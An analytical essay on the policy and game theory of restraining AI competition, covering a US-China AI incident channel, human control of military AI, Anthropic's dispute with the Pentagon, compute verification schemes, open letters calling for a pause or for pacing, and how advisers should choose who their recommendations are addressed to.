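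Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that for the channel to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, then agree with the other on a threshold for passing on a warning. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an AI system that accidentally shuts down a hospital. The system's country of origin would then want the other to know quickly that the shutdown wasn't deliberate. Both governments can therefore gain from the channel even if they are in a prisoner's dilemma over the pace of development. Chris McGuire, a former US security official, thought the September results might be close to the most the relationship would currently allow.

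Competition continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted Chinese access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in overseas data centres. Four days later, Bessent said American developers had to stay ahead because their models were the best defence against attacks that used Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

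The European Union also postponed its duties for high-risk AI, including human oversight. When the European Commission proposed the delay in November 2025, it explained that the technical standards companies needed to comply were late. It also presented the wider package of changes as a way to make European businesses more competitive. Late standards would justify a delay even if Europe had no rivals, so the postponement is weaker evidence of competitive pressure than it seems, unless the EU delays again after the standards are ready.

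### Handing over military decisions

In war, the case for delegation often rests on speed. Suppose a ship detects ten missiles 25 kilometres away, approaching at 900 metres a second. The crew has about 28 seconds to respond. If an officer needs ten seconds to approve each shot, approving all ten takes 100 seconds, and the ship is lost. Since 1980, the US Navy has used the Phalanx, a gun that can find, track and fire at incoming missiles by itself once the crew switches it to automatic.

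The argument is much weaker for a strike that officers plan over several days, since a person has time to review the target. It is also weaker when a country can safely wait. A state whose nuclear submarines would survive a first attack doesn't have to launch within minutes, so it gives up little by keeping the decision with people. In November 2024, Presidents Xi and Biden agreed that people should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

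When both sides delegate military decisions to AI, the speed of their systems creates a further danger. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, compares it in *Army of None* (2018) to the stock market crash of May 2010, when trading programs reacted to one another and prices collapsed within minutes. Exchanges can halt trading, but nobody has that power over a battle. Two states could each prefer that both use slower systems and still fear being the only one to do so.

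According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". These rules differ, because the first would apply to an automatic gun firing at a missile and the second probably wouldn't. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) says China's news agency Xinhua reported only that Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI "under human control". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government had explained how anyone would monitor compliance. Seven weeks before the meeting, US defence secretary Pete Hegseth had announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the use of AI and drones.

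United Nations talks on autonomous weapons have been slow. They began in Geneva in 2014, under a treaty that restricts weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The Geneva group works by consensus, so one state can block a text that everyone else accepts. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3 for further consultations, with Russia, Belarus and North Korea against. The United States voted against a similar resolution a year later. The Geneva group's mandate ran until the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A new treaty without the leading military powers could still discourage smaller states from buying autonomous weapons, but it would not protect its members from the states that stayed out.

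### When a supplier refuses

In 2026 Anthropic tried by itself to limit military delegation to AI. It had signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. The Pentagon later wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic asked for assurances that Claude would not be used for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

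The appeals court that later ruled on the dispute described the refusal more broadly than Amodei had. Its majority opinion, quoted in PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), refers to "contractual prohibitions on the use of Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or domestic surveillance". In his statement of 26 February 2026, Amodei supported partly autonomous weapons like those in use in Ukraine, and accepted that fully autonomous ones might one day be important for defence. He objected that current models weren't reliable enough to choose and attack targets without a person. He refused one kind of delegation for the time being, and Claude remained available for most other military work.

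The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, which kept Claude out of its systems and its contractors' Pentagon work. In August a federal judge in California found one such designation unlawful. On 25 September the appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold another, made under a different law. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have "noble intentions", but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026)). The dissenting judge thought the majority had stretched the law's wording.

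Rivals were ready to replace Claude, and hours after the Pentagon moved against Anthropic in February, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply models for classified work. The contract terms that OpenAI published allow all lawful purposes but forbid the Pentagon to let the models direct autonomous weapons by themselves where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Existing Pentagon policy requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but doesn't ban autonomous weapons. OpenAI's limit therefore depends partly on rules the Pentagon can rewrite, whereas Anthropic wanted a limit the Pentagon couldn't change alone. The published terms don't show whether the Pentagon has used OpenAI's models for anything Anthropic refused.

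Anthropic's refusal kept Claude out of one kind of weapon, but the Pentagon could buy a substitute and make refusing more expensive. This lowered *b*, the payoff from holding back alone in Askell and colleagues' inequality. A second supplier that had planned to insist on the same limits would now expect a larger loss. Someone who wants to restrict autonomous weapons in the United States would do better to ask Congress for a rule that applies to the Pentagon whichever company it buys from. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills on human responsibility in military AI in June, but neither had passed by late November. Even if one passes, it will not govern what rival armies do.

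### What states would have to verify

Governments have sometimes given up weapons without waiting for a rival to do the same. In 1969 President Nixon renounced biological weapons, which the United States could do alone because it had nuclear weapons and hardly needed biological ones. A 1972 treaty banned biological weapons but provided for no routine inspections, so it gave the United States little means of finding out that the Soviet Union had secretly expanded its own programme after joining.

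A verification system for frontier AI would have to show that declared data centres weren't training forbidden models and that no large centre was undeclared. Suppose a model takes 10²⁷ computing operations to train, about as many as today's leading models, and one chip does 10¹⁵ useful operations a second. A site with 100,000 chips would need about 116 days, and it would be hard to hide from satellites because it would use as much electricity as a small city. A hidden site with 5,000 chips would need more than six years.

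That margin could disappear. If better methods cut the computing needed to a tenth, the hidden site would finish in under eight months. A limit on untracked chips that was safe when governments signed the treaty could soon be too loose, so inspectors would have to lower it as methods improved.

Checking the declared sites is harder, since training a model and running one look alike from outside. In *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally record a fingerprint of the model they are training. The developer would give a record of the training run to inspectors, who would repeat small parts of it to see whether the results matched the fingerprints. Governments would also track chips from the factory to prevent training on unrecorded ones.

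Inspectors must also find a breach early enough for the other side to respond. If they take three months to catch China cheating and the United States is nine months ahead, the United States can resume work before China overtakes it. China has no such margin if the United States cheats, so it would need faster detection or some other guarantee. Neither government will admit inspectors who might steal its models, and teams in the race model take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. For both reasons, inspectors could report only whether each country had stayed within the limit.

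Military delegation is even harder to verify. A drone that waits for a pilot's approval can look exactly like one that doesn't, and a software update could turn one into the other overnight. Tamper-proof records could show that someone approved each strike, but few armies would let an enemy read them. The records also wouldn't show whether that person had examined the target.

### Clubs with a price for staying out

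Verification lets a government detect a rival's cheating, but it doesn't make cheating unprofitable. *Climate Clubs* (2015), by the economist William Nordhaus, proposes a remedy for the same problem in climate policy. Countries in a club agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge a uniform tariff on imports from countries that stay out. In Nordhaus's model of 15 regions, no group that cut emissions by much was stable without penalties, but a small tariff was enough to hold a large group together.

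We can estimate how large such a penalty must be from the seven-company layoff model by treating the companies as states with the same payoffs. A member of a full coalition earns 0.0613 and would earn 0.0913 by leaving, so members will stay if they would also lose at least 0.03 in trade by leaving. Smaller coalitions need smaller penalties, about 0.019 for six members and less than 0.004 for four.

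Members must also be willing to impose the penalty, unlike the layoff companies, which wouldn't really carry out their threat to abandon their agreement. The threat of a tariff is easier to believe because a tariff brings in revenue and helps domestic producers, at least if it is small and the other country doesn't retaliate. The members of Nordhaus's club can also punish an outsider while continuing to cooperate with one another.

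For AI, the obvious reward is access to advanced chips, since very few countries can make them or the machines that produce them. A club of chip-making countries could sell freely to any state that limited its frontier training and admitted inspectors. This might work well with a country that wants large data centres but has no chip industry. It would also reduce leakage, because a developer couldn't escape the rules by moving to that country. But withholding chips costs the sellers revenue, so they would be tempted to make exceptions.

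American chip controls don't currently depend on what China does about AI safety, so they give it no reason to hold back and a strong reason to make its own chips. Access to American chips may also be losing its value as a reward. Bessent said in November that China had ordered few of Nvidia's H200 chips, the most advanced it could buy with a licence, because it was trying to develop its own. He thought China was probably many years behind, though as an American official he has an interest in saying so.

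If the club offered China no terms for joining, it would be just one side in the race, and the race model suggests that the added enmity would make both sides less careful. An offer would have to specify the limits China must accept, the chips it would receive in return, and how soon the sellers would restore access after China passed an inspection. American developers would have to accept the same limits and inspections, since China would have little reason to stop while they carried on.

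## Addressing a recommendation to someone who can act on it

The addressee of a recommendation is the actor who is supposed to carry it out. An adviser makes an addressing error when they choose an addressee who would lose by complying and don't say how to change that. One adviser made this error by recommending that one alarm company keep its 800 agents. The company would have lost customers to Brink's, and the adviser suggested no way to reduce or offset that loss.

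Advisers may still ask for a sacrifice if they are open about it. In the layoff example, one company could keep 300 more people employed for $2.25 million a year. An adviser can give the owners that figure and ask whether they are willing to pay it. The recommendation "Society must preserve human oversight" has a different fault. It doesn't name who should act, so every reader can agree with it and wait for someone else to do something.

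### Two letters about slowing down

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023) called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. By 5 May it had 27,565 signatures. No lab paused, and Felstead thinks this was because none could be confident the others would follow.

The signatories described an "out-of-control race" and wanted a public, verifiable pause that included all key actors. But the letter named nobody to set a starting date, inspect the labs or respond if one carried on, so a lab that stopped first would have fallen behind. Felstead's explanation fits an assurance game rather than a prisoner's dilemma, in which trust alone wouldn't have stopped the labs.

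On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier developers published a letter, "Pacing the Frontier". SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day, and the number soon passed 1,200. The letter, which Mowshowitz (2026) reprints in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, says that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The letter therefore appeals to the US government.

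| | 2023 letter | 2026 letter |
|---|---|---|
| **Addressee** | All AI labs, with governments as a fallback | The US government |
| **Request** | Pause the largest training runs for six months | Support an international effort to build tools for pacing frontier AI |
| **Cost of complying** | Up to six months' progress lost to any lab that continues | Money, staff and diplomatic effort |
| **What is missing** | A starting date, an inspector and a penalty | A responsible agency, a budget and a deadline |

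Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the idea of a prisoner's dilemma to countries as well as labs. Even if the US government faces the same dilemma as a lab, it can do what the letter asks without China's cooperation, because funding research on how to verify a slowdown doesn't require it to slow down. An official who wants to race might still refuse, since verification tools would make a later slowdown easier to arrange.

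OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. It was easy to endorse because it calls for neither a stop nor a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes, so their support is weak evidence that they would accept an actual limit. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, which suggests that about 10% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the first evening, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google's AI staff.

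Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had signed the 2023 letter, complained that the new one understated the danger and that "may need the option to buy time" was too timid for a technology that could destroy civilisation. Mowshowitz shares much of his alarm but defends the wording because it allowed people who disagreed about the danger or about whether to slow down yet to sign. The US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI two months later. Nobody has shown that the letter contributed to it, and neither government has agreed to slow down.

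### The recommendations in *Gradual Disempowerment*

Kulveit and colleagues end their paper with a long list of measures, but for most of them they don't name an addressee. For example, parliaments, political parties or software companies could take on "developing faster, more representative, and more robust democratic processes". The second column below gives the most likely addressee for each measure.

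| Recommendation | Who would have to act | Could they afford it? | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure AI's share of the economy and of major corporate decisions | Statistical agencies | Yes | A duty on companies to report |
| Measure AI's share of popular culture and its emotional influence on people | Researchers and online platforms | Researchers could, but platforms might lose users if the results were bad | Access to platforms' data |
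| Measure how complex laws are and how far courts, officials and security services rely on AI | Legislatures and public auditors | Yes, though security services may resist | An auditor with access to secret systems |
| Require human oversight of critical decisions and limit AI's autonomy and ownership of assets | Legislatures | Yes for local services, less easily for industries that compete abroad | Definitions, inspections and a plan for foreign rivals |
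| Tax AI revenue progressively and spend it on people and human work | Legislatures and tax authorities | Yes, if companies can't easily move their profits | Cooperation with other tax authorities |
| Promote norms that favour human agency | Employers, schools, media and the public | Often not alone | An organiser who can bring many people in together |
| Improve democratic processes | Legislatures and election authorities | Yes, but people in office may lose power | A reason for them to share it |
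| Require AI output that people can understand | Regulators | Yes, unless less transparent systems abroad work much better | A common test of understanding |
| Build AI delegates that argue for people's interests | Developers | Yes, if customers will pay | Proof of loyalty, and access for people who can't pay |
| Make institutions robust when they no longer need people | Legislatures and constitution writers | Unknown | A design |
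| Build tools for forecasting and bargaining | Research funders and companies | Yes | Decision-makers who would use them |
| Study how to align whole societies of people and AI systems | Universities and research funders | Yes | A clear goal to work towards |

Measurement is the easiest place to start, because a country that publishes better statistics gives up almost nothing to its rivals. The paper recommends counting AI's share of national income separately from labour and capital. A statistical agency could begin next year by adding a few questions to a business survey it already runs.

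A government could easily afford to adopt the tax, since it would gain revenue, but the tax has a less obvious problem. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if people live on payments from the state while the state is funded by AI profits, the state gains power over them. A law that sets the payments may not be enough to protect people. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, yet in 2016 the governor cut it by about half, and the state's supreme court let the cut stand. A legislature that adopts the tax should therefore also decide who could stop a later government from keeping the money.

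The paper anticipates many of these difficulties. It says companies will try to get around limits on AI, and will try harder the more a limit costs them. It expects such limits to serve mostly as "stopgaps" and acknowledges that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan. Its list is best read as a research agenda. A reader who copies "mandate human oversight" into a letter to a single company sends the recommendation to the wrong recipient, a mistake the paper avoids.

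### From diagnosis to addressee

The four tests for a trap also help an adviser choose an addressee.

| What the adviser finds | Addressee | Request |
|---|---|---|
| Delegating doesn't really benefit the company | The company | Look at the evidence or run a trial |
| The competitors gain, but other people lose | A union, a consumer group or legislators who represent those people | Bargain, sue or legislate |
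| The competitors are in an assurance game | A convener they trust, with an inspector | Set a common starting date and confirm that each is holding back |
| The competitors are in a prisoner's dilemma | A legislature, regulator or tax authority with power over all of them | Make delegating the less profitable choice |
| The rule-maker competes with other states | A coalition of states | Agree on limits, inspections and a price for staying out |

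It makes sense to work through the rows from the top. A company that gains nothing by delegating doesn't need a law to stop it, and a convener can't help competitors who like things as they are. Choosing between the third and fourth rows can be difficult, because many traps look the same from outside. A voluntary scheme is then an easy way to test which one applies, as long as the antitrust risk is acceptable. If a company drops out while its rivals are visibly complying, the adviser has good reason to suspect a prisoner's dilemma and to ask for a binding rule.

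The adviser should then ask whether the new addressee would lose by complying. A governor might lose an employer to a neighboring state, and a legislator might lose donations. A recommendation sent to the government is still misaddressed if the government has its own reasons to ignore it.

### Rewriting "firms should keep humans in the loop"

Suppose an adviser to the alarm industry begins with this common recommendation. It doesn't say which firms should act or what the humans should do. A second draft might read, "Alarm companies should have a person answer every emergency call." The action is now clear, but the recommendation is still wrongly addressed to individual companies, because a company that complies alone earns $2 million a year instead of $6 million.

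The adviser first checks whether automation saves each company more than it loses in business, perhaps by comparing costs and cancellations in towns with and without chatbots. If the savings were smaller, the adviser could send the recommendation and the figures straight to each company. Here the savings are larger, but the adviser also finds that both companies would prefer that neither had automated, since each would then have earned $10 million. If they had preferred automation, the adviser would take the recommendation to a consumer group or the agents' union instead.

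Next the adviser asks what company A would do if B kept its agents. In the assurance game, A would keep its own, so the third draft could read: "The state consumer agency should invite both companies to keep human agents from 1 March, and should publish the results of monthly test calls." A lawyer would have to check that plan. In the prisoner's dilemma, A would automate and earn $12 million, so the recommendation has to go to someone who can bind both companies. The final draft reads:

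> The state legislature should require every company that monitors alarms at addresses in the state, wherever its call centre is, to have a trained person speak to the customer and decide whether to send help. The licensing board should make unannounced test calls to each company every month, including some on which the software's advice is wrong, and publish the results. A company that replaces its agents with software should pay $5 million for each year it does so.

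A company earns at most $4 million a year more by automating than by keeping its agents. If the test calls catch nine violators in ten, the expected fine is $4.5 million, which is enough to deter violations. The misleading test calls catch agents who just repeat what the software tells them. The rule is based on the customer's address, so companies can't avoid it by moving to another state, and the state doesn't need its neighbours to pass the same law.

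The adviser can also recommend that the companies ask the legislature for the law. Each would gain $4 million a year if it passed, less the expense of compliance. American antitrust law generally protects competitors who petition the government together. But lobbying can be a collective action problem too. Suppose a campaign costs $1 million and raises the law's chance of passing by 20 percentage points. Counting only the first year, the campaign is worth $800,000 to each company, so neither would pay for it alone, but both would benefit if they split the bill. A trade association that already collects dues could pay for it.

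### Advice to an imagined ruler

The final draft still relies on legislators to pass a sensible law. The Swedish economist Knut Wicksell criticised this sort of assumption in 1896. The American economist James Buchanan, who set about translating Wicksell's work (*The Constitution of Economic Policy*, Buchanan, 1986), credited him in 1977 with seeing that most economists "talk as if they are advising a benevolent despot" (quoted in Cafe Hayek, *Quotation of the Day*, 2017). Buchanan wrote that no such despot exists. Governments consist of ordinary people, including voters, legislators and officials, who make their own choices.

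The mistake matters because governments can fail as well as markets. The Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* for Buchanan describes how well-organised producers win benefits at the expense of the many, poorly organised consumers. In the alarm industry, the two companies might support the law but persuade the legislature to add an expensive licence that keeps out a third company. Customers would then get human agents but less competition.

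Wicksell thought a tax was justified only if everyone approved it along with the spending it paid for. That rule would protect people from laws that benefit others at their expense, but also let one person block a proposal until the others paid them to agree. Econlib's *James M. Buchanan* notes that Buchanan and Gordon Tullock found unanimity unworkable in practice and looked for weaker versions of the rule. An adviser can still use unanimity as a test by asking who would vote against a proposal and what would change their minds. For example, customers who care only about price might oppose the alarm law but accept it if the companies could still offer a cheaper service that used software for routine questions.

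### The determinacy paradox

*DUP Activities and Economic Theory* (Bhagwati, Brecher and Srinivasan, 1984) studied ways of seeking profit that produce nothing useful. Sometimes people compete for the money an existing policy creates, such as the revenue from a tariff. In other cases they lobby for the tariff itself, so the policy results from the lobbying. An economist who can explain why a government adopted a tariff seems to have left the government no choice about it. If incentives fix what companies, voters and legislators will do, it is hard to see whom advice could move. Bhagwati and his colleagues called this the determinacy paradox.

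O'Flaherty and Bhagwati (1997), in *Will Free Trade with Political Science Put Normative Economists Out of Work?*, compare advising such a government to "advising the San Andreas fault to be quiet". Their example is a model of government debt in which today's majority borrows because a future majority with different tastes will have to repay. Before knowing which group they would belong to, everyone would have preferred a rule against deficits. Once in power, the majority prefers to borrow, and telling it about the rule changes nothing.

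O'Flaherty and Bhagwati reject several proposed solutions, including Buchanan's hope that economists could give useful advice when a society chooses its constitution, before ordinary politics begins. They reply that the people who write constitutions have interests too, and point to New Jersey's constitution, which contains a provision on bingo games for senior citizens.

They also don't accept that a model with two stable outcomes lets an adviser choose the better one. They think two outcomes only show that the model has left out whatever decides between them. This objection seems to apply to every assurance game, but the missing factor in these games is often what each player expects the others to do, and an adviser may be able to change that. If both alarm companies automated out of suspicion, published test calls could give each a reason to trust the other.

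### What advice can still change

O'Flaherty and Bhagwati's own answer is that advisers still have to decide what to say, even if a perfect model could predict it. In the same way, a person has to decide what to drink at breakfast even if a social scientist could predict that they will drink orange juice before milk. Advisers can sensibly give advice if a good model exists in which the outcome depends on what they say. This usually requires that the adviser know something the addressee doesn't, and that their interests overlap.

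Asking a company in a prisoner's dilemma to hold back fails because its interests conflict with the group's. Showing a company that its chatbot loses more money in revenue than it saves can succeed, because the company wants to know. Showing a group of competitors that a law would benefit them all can succeed for the same reason.

O'Flaherty and Bhagwati recommend that economists advise citizens, as Marx and Keynes did, because governments often already know what economists tell them and have other goals. They cite research finding that when policy experts changed their minds about the Vietnam War, news coverage changed, and then public opinion did. One voter has little reason to study alarm regulation, but a consumer group can study it for thousands of members and tell them which legislators voted against it.

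Good advice can also go unused for decades. O'Flaherty and Bhagwati complained that economists had known since at least 1959 that peak-hour tolls on the Hudson River crossings would make New Yorkers better off, but had little idea why nobody had introduced them. The Port Authority began charging many drivers more at peak hours in 2001. An adviser who wants faster results should find out early who is blocking a proposal and what they fear losing.

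Some AI companies have already asked for rules that would bind their rivals. In June 2026, OpenAI called for an international organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when necessary, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog*. By September, AI executives and researchers were urging governments and outside institutions to restrain the whole field (Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026)). A statute could also protect developers legally, since, as Felstead points out, obeying a congressional requirement to stop at a specified level of danger would plainly not be a conspiracy among competitors. But he considers congressional action the least likely solution in the near term, so an adviser who recommends a statute needs a plan for building support.

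### Workers as addressees

In *Automation and Its Discontents*, Sterri and Skjelbred think workers could supply that support. They want a lasting international ban on advanced AI research because they fear such AI could end humanity. Other philosophers had suggested waiting for an AI accident to turn the public against the technology. Sterri and Skjelbred object that a small accident may look like a fixable fault, a large one may come too late, and there may be no warning. Widespread job losses are harder to dismiss, and unions can organise the people who suffer them, even across borders. Small businesses threatened by AI might join them.

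Workers are a good audience because they would benefit from the restriction they are asked to support. But the strategy depends on rapid job losses. If jobs disappear slowly, some workers find new ones, governments calm the rest with small concessions, and people who lose out blame themselves for not learning new skills. Sterri and Skjelbred therefore suggest that people who want a ban might have to oppose measures that slow automation or soften its effects, at least for a while. They concede that this is ethically dubious and that mass unemployment could bring authoritarian governments to power. They also worry that workers won't trust a movement that did nothing to protect their jobs. One group might have to speed up automation while another organised the people harmed, and the plan could collapse if the public found out.

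Waiting for mass layoffs would also weaken the unions that are supposed to win the ban. A union might settle for limits on how its members' employers use AI and have no interest in what developers train. Sterri and Skjelbred themselves warn that a ban on using AI probably wouldn't stop research into more dangerous systems.

An adviser can use the better half of the proposal alone. Unions can bargain over AI now, as the Hollywood writers did, and support laws that cover employers without a union. If the goal is to limit frontier model training, the adviser must also explain to union members why that matters to them.

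### Should the leading company set the pace?

If advisers encourage companies to lobby for binding rules, the companies will try to write them. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to giving Dario Amodei that role. He believes Amodei is sincere about the dangers of AI. But he argues that all of Amodei's September proposals would benefit Anthropic, which was then winning the race and preparing to sell shares, and that the company could revise them whenever they got in its way.

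Karpf's most concrete criticism is of embedded evaluators. He rejects Amodei's comparison with bank supervisors, whom banks admit because the government requires it and can fine them heavily. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators doing similar work for a fifth of that salary will eventually apply for jobs at the company they inspect. If Anthropic's funders pay them well instead, the evaluators will depend on those funders. He fears a repeat of Enron, the energy company whose auditor, Arthur Andersen, failed to stop its fraud.

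Amodei's November principles would make embedded evaluators compulsory, which addresses part of this, but they left open who would write the details. A company's support for a rule makes it easier for legislators to pass, and the company's self-interest makes that support more believable. But that support isn't a reason to let the company choose the definitions and exemptions, which it could use to burden its rivals more than itself.

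Congress could give that work to an agency that publishes its drafts and hears from smaller developers, unions and consumer groups before it decides. It could also fund evaluators through a charge on every frontier developer, so that no evaluator depended on the company it was inspecting. Senior American bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they supervised, and AI evaluators could face a similar rule. Karpf also repeats Lina Khan's point that the Federal Trade Commission, which she used to chair, could enforce existing law against AI companies much more aggressively. An adviser can ask the commission to do that today, without waiting for Congress or for Anthropic's approval.
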